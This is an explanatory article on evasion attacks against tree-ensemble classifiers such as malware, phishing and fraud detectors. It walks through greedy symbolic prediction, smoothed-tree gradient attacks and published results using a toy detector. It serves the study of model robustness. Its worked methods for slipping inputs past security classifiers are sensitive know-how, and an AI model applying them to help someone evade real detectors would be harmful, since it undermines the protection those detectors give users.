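# Gradient-based evasion attacks on tree ensembles

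## What is a tree ensemble, and what counts as evading one?

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees. The two main kinds are random forests and gradient boosted trees. Engineers use both for tables of numbers with one row per email, bank transfer or program file. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, described a boosting library that was already a standard tool. Of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published in 2015, 17 used it, on tasks that included malware classification. Fraud detection is another common use.

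Tasks like these have an opponent, such as a spammer who can reword a message and try again after it lands in the junk folder. In an evasion attack like this, the attacker changes an input at prediction time so that a trained model misclassifies it. The attacker does not change the training data or the model.

Attacks on neural networks usually find such a change by following the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input. The gradient is the list of derivatives that give how fast the output changes as each number in the input changes. Tree ensembles have no useful gradient because of the way a tree computes its output.

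### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no tests. Each test sits at a node and compares one feature (one of the numbers that describe the input) with a fixed number, the threshold. A small tree might first check whether x1 is at least 0.55. If so, it ends at a leaf with the value +0.5. If not, it checks whether x2 is below 0.35, which leads to a leaf of +0.5 for yes and −1.5 for no. An input with x1 = 0.52 and x2 = 0.38 fails both tests and gets −1.5.

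The training algorithm picks the features and thresholds greedily. It starts at the top node, evaluates the possible splits on the training examples there, keeps the best one and repeats the process in each branch (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*). The algorithm judges splits by a measure such as information gain or Gini impurity, both of which favor splits that separate the classes cleanly.

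A single tree tends to be inaccurate. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) grew each tree on a different random sample of the training set and allowed only a small random group of features at each node. The trees therefore make partly different mistakes, many of which cancel out when each tree's prediction counts as one vote. On a zip-code data set with ten classes, the individual trees had an estimated error rate of 20.6%, while a forest of 200 trees had an error rate of 6.3%. Some software, including the Python library scikit-learn, averages the trees' class probabilities instead of counting votes (*Ensemble methods*, scikit-learn user guide).

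With two classes, either kind of forest can be written as a sum. If each leaf that votes "malicious" has the value +1 and each leaf that votes "benign" has the value −1, the sign of the total gives the majority vote. If the leaves hold probabilities of "malicious" instead, subtracting 0.5 from each leaf's value makes the sign of the total give the predicted class.

Gradient boosting produces a sum directly. The algorithm adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to whatever the existing total still gets wrong. So for both kinds of model we can write

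F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x),

where K is the number of trees, f_t(x) is the value of the leaf that x reaches in tree t, and F(x) is the score. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, use this form for both, with the usual rule that the model assigns the positive class when the score is above 0. Boosting software often reports a probability, which it gets by applying a sigmoid (an S-shaped function that maps 0 to 0.5) to the score. The sigmoid is an increasing function, so this changes no decision.

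### The gradient in "gradient boosted"

Gradient boosted trees are trained using the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's predictions, but a gradient-based evasion attack needs the gradient with respect to the input.

Friedman (1999), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, starts from a loss, a function that measures how badly a score fits the true label. In each round, his algorithm computes the negative derivative of each training example's loss with respect to its current score, then fits the next tree to these values as targets. For labels of +1 and −1, he uses the loss log(1 + exp(−2yF)), where y is the label and F the score, which gives each example a target of 2y / (1 + exp(2yF)). A malicious training example (y = +1) with a current score of −2 gets a target of about 1.96. One that already scores +2 gets about 0.04, so the next tree is fitted to change its score very little.

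Chen and Guestrin's library sets its leaf values from the same kind of derivative. The value of a leaf is −G / (H + λ), where G is the sum of the first derivatives over the training examples in that leaf, H is the sum of the second derivatives, and λ is a penalty that keeps leaf values small. If the loss is half the squared error, the leaf value is the sum of the residuals y − F divided by n + λ, where n is the number of examples in the leaf.

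Every derivative here is with respect to the score, at a training example. When training ends, what remains is a set of thresholds and leaf values. An attacker wants to know something else, namely how the score responds when x1 or x2 moves a little. The chain rule shows how the two are related:

∂loss/∂x1 = (∂loss/∂F) × (∂F/∂x1).

Boosting uses the first factor, which an attacker who knows the score can also compute. But the second factor is zero at almost every input, so the product is too.

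### A three-tree detector

To see why, take a toy malware detector with two features, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and three trees:

- Tree A gives −1 if x1 is below 0.5, and +1 otherwise.
- Tree B gives +1 if x2 is below 0.4, and −1.2 otherwise.
- Tree C is the small tree from above. It gives +0.5 if x1 is at least 0.55; otherwise it gives +0.5 if x2 is below 0.35 and −1.5 if not.

The detector flags an input as malicious when the score is above 0. The attacker's file has the features (0.62, 0.30), so its score is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the detector correctly flags it.

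The trees contain two thresholds for x1 (0.5 and 0.55) and two for x2 (0.35 and 0.4). Together these cut the square of possible inputs into a grid of nine cells:

| | x1 below 0.5 | x1 from 0.5 to below 0.55 | x1 at least 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x2 below 0.35** | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 (the attacker's file) |
| **x2 from 0.35 to below 0.4** | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| **x2 at least 0.4** | −3.7 | −1.7 | 0.3 |

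Suppose the attacker shifts the file from (0.62, 0.30) to (0.60, 0.33). No test result changes, so the input reaches the same three leaves and the score stays at 2.5. The score is constant for every move within a cell, so the derivative there is zero. At the edge of a cell, the score usually jumps. With x2 at 0.30, it falls from 2.5 to 0.5 as x1 drops below 0.5, and the derivative does not exist at the jump.

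Three of the nine cells have a negative score. The attacker needs to reach one of them, which requires changing both features. With x2 fixed at 0.30, the score never drops below 0.5 whatever x1 is, and with x1 fixed at 0.62, it never drops below 0.3.

It is often more convenient to identify a cell by its leaves than by its borders. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, call the list of leaves that an input reaches, one per tree, its leaf tuple. Each leaf covers a box in the input space, and the inputs with a given leaf tuple are those in the overlap of the boxes, which is again a box. Some combinations have no overlap. In the example there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 ways to pick one leaf from each tree, but four of them contradict themselves, such as those that require x1 to be both below 0.5 and at least 0.55. That leaves eight valid tuples for nine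 grid cells. The discrepancy comes from the right-hand column, where the upper two cells share a tuple: Tree C has no test on x2 once x1 reaches 0.55, so nothing happens at the 0.35 line there and the two cells are really one box. (The top middle cell also has a score of 2.5, but it gets there through a different leaf of Tree C, so it counts separately.)

For a realistic model, this table is too large to write out. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attacked boosted ensembles of 200 trees with a depth of 8. A tree of that depth has up to 256 leaves, so the ensemble has up to 256²⁰⁰ tuples, a number with 482 digits. Many of those will be contradictory, but an attacker still can't go through the rest one by one.

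### The evasion problem and its distances

Any flagged input can evade a detector if the attacker may replace it with something else entirely. The interesting question is how little has to change. Kantchelian and colleagues state it as an optimisation problem. Given an input x, a classifier c and a distance d, find the x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x).

The minimal evasion distance of x is the distance from x to the closest evading input. Finding it exactly is computationally hard in general, but the distance from x to any evading input is an upper bound on it.

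The distance is a proxy for how hard the change is for the attacker to make, and the literature mostly uses four distances. The last column below gives their values for a move from (0.62, 0.30) to (0.48, 0.37), where the score is −1.5 and the detector no longer flags the file. Closer evading inputs exist, so these are not the minimal distances.

| Distance | What it measures | Value for this move |
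|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed features | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.14 + 0.07 = 0.21 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | √(0.14² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.157 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.14 |

The choice of distance affects what the best attack looks like. L0 counts how many features change, regardless of how much, so the best attack alters few features by any amount. Under L-infinity, the best attack tends to alter many features slightly, because once one feature has moved by 0.14, the attacker can move all the others by up to 0.14 without increasing the distance. Kantchelian and colleagues also allow a weighted L0, for cases where some features are harder to alter than others. If every feature is either 0 or 1, the choice matters much less, because L1 equals L0, L2 is the square root of L0, and L-infinity is 1 for any change.

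Distances also depend on the features' units, except under L0. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 means little if one feature is a file size in bytes and another is a proportion. Chen, Zhang and colleagues scale every feature to between 0 and 1 before measuring distance, so that 0.1 is a tenth of each feature's range.

The cells with x1 below 0.5 don't include 0.5 itself, so an attacker coming from the right has to step past that border, by however small an amount. The minimal distance may therefore be a limit that no evading input attains. Kantchelian and colleagues handle this by adding a margin of 0.0001 in their computations.

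Many experiments instead set a distance budget. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, fix a maximum L-infinity distance δ and count x′ as a successful attack if it is less than δ from x, the model classifies x correctly, and x′ gets a different label from x. They require x to be correctly classified because a malicious file that the detector already misses has nothing to evade. For a correctly classified input, an attack within the budget exists exactly when the minimal evasion distance is below δ. However, a reader can't convert a success rate at some δ into an average minimal distance, or the reverse, without knowing how the distances vary from input to input.

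All of these definitions concern feature space, the numbers that the model receives. The distance alone doesn't determine whether the attacker can produce a working program with the features (0.48, 0.37).

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the whole model, which for a tree ensemble means every tree's structure, thresholds and leaf values. For the toy detector, that is enough to write out the nine-cell table. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs.

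A black-box attacker learns much more from a detector that returns scores than from one that returns only labels. Suppose the attacker raises x2 from 0.30 to 0.41 and leaves x1 at 0.62, and the score falls from 2.5 to 0.3. If the detector returns scores, the attacker learns that x2 matters a great deal and that the file is now close to passing. If it returns only labels, the attacker sees "malicious" both times and the attempt looks like a failure. Zhang and colleagues call attacks that work from labels alone decision-based. Attacks also differ in whether they need the training data, and one of the earlier attacks in their comparison needs it in addition to the trees.

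Kantchelian and colleagues want to measure the robustness of the model itself, so they give the attacker white-box access, even though this assumption is often criticized as unrealistic, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues note. An attack that fails for lack of information is little evidence of robustness, since a better-informed attacker might succeed. An exact minimal evasion distance, computed with full access, is a lower bound on the change any attacker in feature space must make, regardless of what they know.

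## Where can an attacker get a gradient if the model has none?

The standard gradient attacks do nothing when someone runs them directly on a tree ensemble. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

Here ε is the distance budget, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function turns each derivative into +1, −1 or 0. Inside a cell every derivative is 0, so x′ = x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of the same kind and moves the input back within ε of the original whenever a step takes it farther away. If the gradient is zero, repeating the step still doesn't change the input.

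PGD often begins from a random point near x, but the gradient is zero there too, so each start is one random guess. For the three-tree detector and the file at (0.62, 0.30), only about 3.4% of the points within an L-infinity budget of 0.13 evade detection.

The edges of the cells are no more useful to an attacker. The score jumps there, so it has no derivative, and an input with continuous features almost never lies on an edge because the edges take up no area.

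A zero gradient does not rule out a nearby evading input, because it describes only changes too small to leave the cell. The toy detector's output is constant around the attacker's file, yet an input 0.10 away evades it. Some detector designers still count the missing gradient as protection. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a design for intrusion detection, adds boosted trees to a pool of classifiers partly because gradient directions computed on trees are uninformative. Chen and colleagues had already warned that the missing gradient might lead people to think trees are more robust than neural networks, a belief their own attacks contradicted.

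Neural networks have a similar problem called gradient masking, in which a defense makes the gradient useless to an attacker but doesn't remove the inputs that evade the model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), one network with such a defense misclassified up to 71.25% of the inputs that attackers had crafted on a substitute model.

An attacker who wants a direction to move in has several substitutes for the missing gradient:

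- With finite differences, the attacker changes a feature by a definite amount and compares the scores before and after.
- With smoothing, the attacker copies the trees and replaces each yes/no test with a sigmoid, which gives the copy a gradient, as Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, do.
- With a surrogate, the attacker trains a differentiable model to imitate the trees and attacks that model in their place, much as *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses changes computed on a neural network against a random forest.
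- With query-based estimates, the attacker sends many slightly shifted inputs to the model and infers a promising direction from the answers.

### Finite differences with a fixed step

The usual finite-difference estimate of a derivative is

(F(x + δ in feature j) − F(x)) / δ,

where δ is a small number. On a smooth function, a smaller δ generally gives a better estimate. On trees, a small δ gives zero. For the file at (0.62, 0.30), a step of 0.01 in either feature stays inside the cell. A step of 0.10 takes x2 to 0.40, where the score is 0.3, so the estimate is (0.3 − 2.5)/0.10 = −22. A step of 0.20 reaches the same score and gives −11. These numbers depend on δ as much as on the model. Meanwhile the estimate for x1 is 0 for any upward step, because both of its thresholds lie below 0.62.

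Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how badly finite-difference attacks can mislead a tester. They attacked an XGBoost phishing detector with ZOO, which estimates gradients from finite differences, and averaged the detector's accuracy over L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The average was 0.980, compared with 0.981 without an attack. Under Square Attack, a random search that keeps changes that raise the loss, the same detector averaged 0.362.

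The two attacks had different query budgets, but running ZOO for more steps didn't make it more effective on the phishing data. In a separate test, Rajhans and Khawarev varied the number of steps from 20 to 200, and the average accuracy stayed at 0.920. On a network-intrusion data set, ZOO reduced XGBoost's accuracy from 0.974 to 0.886, but Square Attack brought the average down to 0.299.

ZOO also had more success against a random forest on the phishing data, where accuracy averaged 0.915 under attack, compared with 0.977 on clean data. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to averaging, which they say gives a forest smoother boundaries. But a forest's score is also constant within each cell. Their forest's trees were up to 12 levels deep, compared with 6 for XGBoost. Deeper trees can hold far more thresholds, so a step of a given size may simply cross one more often.

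The same difficulty arises with any model that returns only labels, including a neural network. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) point out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that a label doesn't respond to small changes in the input, so finite differences fail there too.

### Changing the most useful feature

A white-box attacker doesn't have to guess δ, because the thresholds mark every place where the score can change. Kantchelian and colleagues use this in an attack that computes exact score differences and never divides by a step size. For a flagged file, it works as follows:

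1. Consider every input that differs from the current one in exactly one feature, by any amount.
2. Move to the one with the lowest score.
3. Stop if the score is no longer positive. Otherwise, start again from the new input.

Kantchelian and colleagues' version starts from a negative score and raises it, but the logic is the same. The method is a form of coordinate descent, which improves one variable at a time. It is greedy because it takes the largest immediate gain and never looks ahead. They designed it for the L0 distance, which counts the changed features.

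The first step has to check only a finite number of candidates, even though a feature can take infinitely many values. A feature with 12 thresholds has 13 intervals, and the score is constant within each one as long as the other features don't change. Over all the features, the number of candidates is therefore about |f|, the total number of tests in the model.

Brute force would score each candidate separately by sending it through all |T| trees. The average tree has |f|/|T| tests, and if it is balanced, an input passes about log(|f|/|T|) of them on the way to a leaf. One greedy step then takes

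O(|f| |T| log(|f|/|T|))

time, where O means "up to a constant factor". One of the models that Kantchelian and colleagues attacked has 1,000 trees of depth 4, so up to 15,000 tests. With 15,000 candidates, 1,000 trees and 4 tests per tree, the attacker makes 60 million comparisons to choose a single pixel. Most of them are redundant, because a tree that doesn't test the changed feature gives the same output as before.

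### Symbolic prediction

Kantchelian and colleagues avoid the repetition with an algorithm they call symbolic prediction, which they summarize as fast finite differences for tree ensembles. The name comes from symbolic execution, a technique for running a program on an unspecified input while tracking the conditions that the input must meet.

The algorithm sends a copy of the current input down each tree, allowing one feature, not yet chosen, to take a different value. At every node, it checks both branches. If the current value satisfies the test for a branch, the input can follow that branch unchanged. Otherwise, the tested feature must be the one that changes, and the algorithm records the interval that its new value must lie in. Later tests on the same feature can narrow the interval. The algorithm drops a branch as soon as it would require a second changed feature or a value that contradicts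 an earlier test.

For each leaf that it reaches by changing a feature, the algorithm records the feature, the interval and the leaf's value. It then subtracts the value of the tree's current leaf to get a (feature, interval, score change) entry. Because the trees' outputs are added together, moving a feature to a given value changes the ensemble's score by the sum of the score changes in all entries for that feature whose interval contains the value. Trees without a matching entry keep their current leaf and add nothing to the sum.

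The algorithm visits each node at most once. It may have to copy its record of the conditions at a node, and that record grows with depth, so a balanced tree with n tests takes O(n log n) time. Finding the best total then takes O(L log L), where L is the number of entries, which can't exceed the number of leaves in the model. Altogether, one greedy step takes

O(|f| log |f|).

Kantchelian and colleagues' bounds imply that the algorithm improves on brute force by a factor of |T| × log(|f|/|T|) / log |f|, ignoring constant factors. This is the number of trees times a ratio of logarithms below 1, and it comes to about 280 for the 1,000-tree model. They call the improvement exponential, which their bounds don't support, but it is still a large saving for anyone who needs many evading inputs. They used the algorithm to create more than 11 million altered images for a robust training method.

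### The attack on the three-tree detector

The file starts at (0.62, 0.30) with a score of 2.5. Trees A and B have one test each, so each gives one entry. A's output drops from +1 to −1 if x1 goes below 0.5, and B's drops from +1 to −1.2 if x2 reaches 0.4.

Tree C first tests whether x1 is at least 0.55. The file passes and reaches its current leaf, which has the value +0.5 and needs no entry. If x1 falls below 0.55, the next test is whether x2 is below 0.35. The file's x2 is 0.30, so it passes and reaches another leaf with the value +0.5, for a score change of 0. The algorithm drops the remaining leaf, with the value −1.5, because reaching it requires changing both x1 and x2.

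The table gives the entries for this first round, and for a second round after x2 has moved to 0.40.

| Tree | First round, from (0.62, 0.30) | Second round, from (0.62, 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | x1 below 0.5: −2 | x1 below 0.5: −2 |
| **B** | x2 at least 0.4: −2.2 | x2 below 0.4: +2.2 |
| **C** | x1 below 0.55: 0 | x1 below 0.55: −2 |

In the first round, moving x1 below 0.5 changes the score by −2 + 0 = −2, the largest drop possible from changing x1. Raising x2 to 0.4 changes it by −2.2. The attack therefore changes x2, and the score falls to 0.3, which the detector still flags.

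Moving x2 to 0.40 also changes the effect of x1. An input that takes the lower branch of Tree C now ends at −1.5 instead of +0.5. Moving x1 below 0.5 therefore reduces the outputs of Tree A and Tree C by 2 each. The total score falls by 4 to −3.7, and the file passes as benign after two changes.

### What the greedy rule misses

An attack has to change at least two features here, so no attack does better than this one under L0. Under L-infinity, its change was larger than necessary, because it moved x1 from 0.62 to just under 0.5, slightly more than 0.12. With x2 at 0.40, x1 only had to go below 0.55, where the score is −1.7. The largest change would then have been the 0.10 in x2.

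The greedy rule ranks moves by their scores, regardless of how far each one goes. In the second round, any drop of more than 0.3 would have been enough, but the rule selected the drop of 4 over the drop of 2, even though the extra margin does not reduce the distance.

An attacker could afterwards try moving each changed feature back toward its original value as long as the file still passes. In this case the result depends on the order. If the attacker moves x1 first, it can return to just under 0.55, and the largest change is 0.10. If the attacker moves x2 first, it can return to 0.35, where the score is −1.5. But then x1 has to stay below 0.5, because crossing that threshold would raise the score back to 0.5, so the largest change stays above 0.12.

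An attacker who tests one feature at a time can also miss a useful move. Suppose the detector consisted of Tree C alone. The file would evade it with x1 below 0.55 and x2 at 0.35 or more, but changing either feature by itself leaves the score at 0.5. The score differences therefore don't show the attacker that two modest changes together would be enough. In a large ensemble, the greedy rule would probably change other features that do show a gain, and might change more of them than necessary.

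Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing one feature at a time leaves an attack with a larger perturbation than it needs. They tested a method that starts from an input that already evades the model and moves it closer to the original, one feature and one cell at a time. On boosted trees for handwritten digits, the average L2 distance from the original was 0.229 over 500 test images. Changing one tree's leaf at a time, which can shift several features together, reduced it to 0.108. On a physics data set, the reduction was much smaller, from 0.011 to 0.009. These figures don't measure the attack by Kantchelian and colleagues, which starts from the original input and can jump over many cells at once. But that attack has a similar problem, because a leaf several levels down depends on several features jointly, and changing one of them often isn't enough to reach it.

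Even with a working gradient, an attacker can miss the shortest route to a flipped decision. Castiglione and colleagues, who run gradient descent on smoothed trees, note that this route can lead over a hill in the direction opposite to the gradient.

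## How does smoothing the trees make gradient descent possible?

The greedy attack changes one feature at a time, so it can miss two changes that help only when made together, as in Tree C. A smoothed ensemble, a copy of the trees with sigmoids in place of yes/no tests, has a gradient that covers every feature at once.

Castiglione and colleagues use such a copy in their Smoothed Tree Attack (STA). The copy needs no training, but it reuses the trees' structure, thresholds and leaf values, along with a few statistics from the training data, so the attacker needs white-box access.

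### From a yes/no test to a sigmoid

In an ordinary tree, an input either passes the test "is x1 at least 0.55?" or fails it, and 0.56 passes just as fully as 0.90. In the smoothed copy, the "yes" branch gets a weight between 0 and 1:

s((x_j − v) / (τ × σ_j)), with s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x_j is the value of feature j, v is the threshold, σ_j is the standard deviation of that feature in the training data, and τ is the temperature. The "no" branch gets the rest of the weight. Dividing by the standard deviation lets the same temperature work for features on different scales, such as a file size in bytes and a proportion.

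The product τ × σ_j, or the scale for short, determines how gradual the transition is. An input at the threshold gives each branch a weight of 0.5. The "yes" branch gets a weight of 0.73 when the input is one scale above the threshold, and 0.993 when it is five scales above.

An input therefore reaches every leaf of the tree to some extent. A leaf's weight is the product of the branch weights along its path, and the tree's output is the weighted average of its leaf values. Take Tree C with a scale of 0.1 and the file at (0.62, 0.30). The test on x1 sends a weight of s(0.7) = 0.668 to the leaf for large x1. The remaining 0.332 goes on to the test on x2, which splits it into 0.207 for the other +0.5 leaf and 0.125 for the −1.5 leaf. The output is

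0.5 × 0.668 + 0.5 × 0.207 − 1.5 × 0.125 ≈ 0.25,

compared with 0.5 in the original tree.

The copy's score is the sum of these outputs, and it has a derivative everywhere. The attack then works much like PGD on a neural network:

1. Compute the gradient of the copy's loss with respect to the input.
2. Add it to the input, which raises the loss. For a correctly flagged file, this means lowering the score.
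3. If a feature has gone past its permitted range, move it back.
4. Repeat, then check the result on the original trees.

Castiglione and colleagues count only the mistakes that the original ensemble makes. Fooling the copy is worth nothing by itself.

### A gradient for the three-tree detector

The table gives each tree's output and derivatives at (0.62, 0.30) with a scale of 0.1 for both features.

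| Tree | Original output | Smoothed output | Derivative for x1 | Derivative for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.54 | 3.56 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0.41 | 0 | −4.33 |
| **C** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.67 | −1.56 |
| **Total** | 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.23 | −5.89 |

To lower the score, the attacker moves against the signs of the gradient, so x1 goes down and x2 goes up. A step of 0.10 in each leads to (0.52, 0.40). The original detector gives this point a score of 1 − 1.2 − 1.5 = −1.7, and the file passes. The L-infinity distance is 0.10, while the greedy attack needed slightly more than 0.12. (STA adds the gradient itself and not its signs, but the two derivatives are so similar in size here that the direction is almost the same.)

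The gradient doesn't determine how long the step should be. After a step of 0.09, the copy's score is about −0.05 but the original score is still 0.5, so an attacker who stopped as soon as the copy's score turned negative would have stopped too early.

On Tree C alone, the greedy attack finds no useful first move, but the smoothed tree gives an eighth of its weight to the −1.5 leaf, and its gradient shows how to increase that weight. A step of 0.08 against the gradient's signs leads to (0.54, 0.38), where the original Tree C gives −1.5. Smoothing can therefore find a joint change that single-feature score differences miss, at least when the leaf is close enough to have a noticeable weight.

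### The choice of temperature

How much weight nearby leaves get depends on the temperature. With the file still at (0.62, 0.30), where the original score is 2.5, the copy changes as follows:

| Scale | Copy's score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 | (0.0024, −0.011) |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | (5.23, −5.89) |
| 1 | 0.04 | (0.74, −0.79) |

With a scale of 0.01, the smoothed copy is almost identical to the original, including its flat surface. The file is five scales from the nearest threshold for x2 and seven from the nearest one for x1, so the sigmoids have nearly leveled off there. The gradient is so small that adding it hardly moves the file.

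The gradient's signs are still correct, so a sign-based step would work here, but it would stop working at even lower temperatures. At a scale of 0.001, the sigmoid in Tree A differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁵². Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, so the usual formula for the derivative, s(1 − s)/scale, gives exactly 0.

At a scale of 1, by contrast, the gradient is usable, but the copy blurs the trees so much that its score for the file is barely above zero. A step of 0.04 to (0.58, 0.34) turns the copy's score negative, but the file is still in its original cell, so its score from the original trees remains 2.5.

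Castiglione and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1 and saw both problems. A temperature of 0.1 usually gave a stronger attack than 0.001. On German Credit, a data set for predicting credit risk, a temperature of 1 did poorly because inputs that fooled the copy often didn't fool the original. The best temperature varied by data set, so they tried every setting on each one. An attacker who has the trees can do the same and check every result, but each extra temperature requires another run.

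### Adding noise to one feature at a time

Even at a reasonable temperature, the smoothed surface has nearly flat areas where gradient descent gets stuck. Castiglione and colleagues therefore add noise. At each step, they pick one feature at random and multiply it by 1 ± ξ, where ξ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.

Suppose the scale is 0.01 and the noise multiplies x2 by 1.3, moving it from 0.30 to 0.39. The original score doesn't change, but x2 is now one scale below the threshold at 0.40. The smoothed score's derivative with respect to x2 changes from −0.011 to about −43, so the next gradient step can push x2 across the threshold.

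They change a single feature because every border between cells is perpendicular to one feature's axis, so the shortest way across it is to change that feature alone. Multiplying keeps the noise in proportion to the feature's value, which is useful when one feature runs into the millions and another never exceeds 1, but a feature whose value is 0 gets no noise.

The attack with noise lowered the model's accuracy more than the attack without it in 15 of 18 settings and tied in the other three. Most of the gains were small. The largest was on German Credit with XGBoost, where accuracy under attack fell to 36.28% with noise and 42.49% without. Those results had a standard deviation of 8 to 9 percentage points across the three cross-validation folds, so the size of that gain is uncertain, although the direction is consistent.

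### Sampling one path per tree

Computing the full gradient is slow for deep trees because every leaf has some weight, so the attacker has to visit them all. This means evaluating 15 tests in a full tree of depth 4 and 255 in one of depth 8, while an ordinary prediction needs only 4 and 8 tests, respectively.

Castiglione and colleagues reduce the cost with the log-derivative trick, which is common in reinforcement learning. If w is a leaf's weight, then

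∇w = w × ∇log w.

A tree's output is the sum of w × (leaf value) over its leaves, so its gradient is the sum of w × (leaf value) × ∇log w. Since the weights add up to 1, this is an average, and the attacker can estimate it by picking a leaf at random with probability w and computing (leaf value) × ∇log w for that leaf. The weight w is a product of branch weights, so log w is a sum with one term for each test on the path. The attacker sends the input down each tree once, choosing a branch at random at every node and adding up the gradients of these terms along the way.

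For Tree C with a scale of 0.1, one draw gives one of three estimates:

| Leaf | Probability | Estimate for x1 | Estimate for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **+0.5**, x1 at least 0.55 | 0.668 | 1.66 | 0 |
| **+0.5**, x1 below 0.55 and x2 below 0.35 | 0.207 | −3.34 | −1.89 |
| **−1.5**, x1 below 0.55 and x2 at least 0.35 | 0.125 | 10.02 | −9.34 |

These average to the exact gradient of (1.67, −1.56) when weighted by their probabilities. But a single draw can be far off, and about one in five has the wrong sign for x1. Castiglione and colleagues still found that one path per tree was enough. They suspect that the errors largely cancel across the many trees of an ensemble. This seems plausible for the 100-tree forests they tested, but would be less so for a model with three trees.

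### Limits based on percentiles

STA limits how far each feature can move using percentiles of the training data, instead of an L-infinity budget in the features' own units. With a tolerance of 0.2, a feature may move by up to 20 percentile points in either direction. If there are 1,000 training examples and the input's value ranks 500th, the attacker can choose anything between the 300th and the 700th value.

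This tolerance adapts to each feature's distribution. A change of 20 percentile points may be tiny where training values lie close together, but it can be huge in a long tail. The tolerance also allows large changes. At 0.2, a typical feature can take any value in a range that covers two-fifths of the training data, and at 0.5, a median value can become any value between the smallest and the largest. A success rate at a tolerance of 0.2 is therefore not comparable with one at an L-infinity distance of 0.2, even if the features run from 0 to 1.

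### What the attack achieved

Castiglione and colleagues tested random forests and XGBoost models on German Credit, on Adult (where the task is to predict whether a person's salary is above a cutoff) and on a breast-cancer data set. The forests had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 4.

They compared STA with two attacks that use only the model's outputs: NES, which estimates a gradient from the outputs for random nearby inputs, and GenAttack, a genetic algorithm that uses no gradient. The table shows the model's accuracy under each attack at a tolerance of 0.2, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The STA column is for the version that computes the full gradient.

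| Model and data | No attack | STA | GenAttack | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forest**, German Credit | 71.89% | 44.80% | 42.90% | 45.60% |
| **Forest**, Adult | 77.59% | 7.07% | 7.63% | 7.24% |
| **Forest**, Breast Cancer | 95.43% | 7.38% | 8.09% | 10.55% |
| **XGBoost**, German Credit | 75.29% | 42.29% | 25.39% | 41.49% |
| **XGBoost**, Adult | 85.28% | 0.76% | 0.82% | 0.98% |
| **XGBoost**, Breast Cancer | 95.95% | 7.56% | 7.38% | 9.14% |

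Part of the fall from 85.28% to 0.76% on Adult comes from the generous limits, because random changes within the same limits already reduced that model's accuracy to 44.66%. On the breast-cancer data, random changes did much less damage and left XGBoost at 84.53%, so the search accounts for most of the drop in accuracy there.

In most rows the three attacks are about equally strong. The exception is XGBoost on German Credit, where GenAttack reduced accuracy to 25.39% and STA only to 42.29%. So for about 17% of the test examples, an evading input existed within the limits but STA failed to find it. Adding noise closed only part of the gap. The smoothed gradient often gives an attacker a good direction, but an attack that uses it isn't necessarily the strongest, even though the gradient is computed from the model's internals.

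STA's clearer advantage is speed. In tests on the random forests, run on a cluster with NVIDIA Titan V GPUs, it was more than 10 times faster than NES and over 100 times faster than GenAttack. Sampling one path per tree made STA another 2 to 8 times faster, with only slightly weaker results. GenAttack generally took longer at small tolerances, because it stops once it succeeds and success was harder to reach. STA's running time hardly depended on the tolerance.

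The table includes no attack that searches the trees' leaves or computes the exact minimum. Zhang and colleagues had published their search over leaf tuples in 2020, two years before STA. Castiglione and colleagues argue that exact methods are impractical for hundreds of trees, thousands of features and millions of inputs, but their experiments were much smaller. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) ran an exact solver from 2021 on forests of 100 trees with a depth of 5. It took about 1.1 seconds per input on a breast-cancer data set and 43 seconds on a diabetes data set. An exact comparison on at least a sample of inputs was probably feasible, and it would have shown how many evading inputs all the attacks in the table missed.

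The forests were also shallow. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, point out that standard software grows random forest trees in full by default. The trees in their forests for the Adult dataset had an average depth of 48.9. Sampling should keep the gradient computation manageable for trees this deep, but a leaf's weight can be a product of dozens of factors, and results at depth 4 provide little evidence about how useful the gradient would be.

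### Claims that trees are immune to gradients

*Soft Learning* (2026) includes a theorem of "partial adversarial immunity" for mixtures of models. It applies when models with a constant output in each cell, such as random forests, hold more than half of the weight and agree on the correct class. The mixture's decision then stays the same if a gradient-based change keeps the input in the same cell of each of these models. But an attacker with a smoothed copy uses its gradient to choose a step that leaves the cell. The paper leaves open attacks that transfer from another model, and an attack on a smoothed copy is essentially one of these.

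Rajhans and Khawarev likewise treat random forests and XGBoost as models that can't be attacked with FGSM or PGD. This is true of the original trees, but both methods run on a smoothed copy, as do many others. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, counts 19 gradient-based attacks on tabular models, most of them adapted from attacks on image classifiers.

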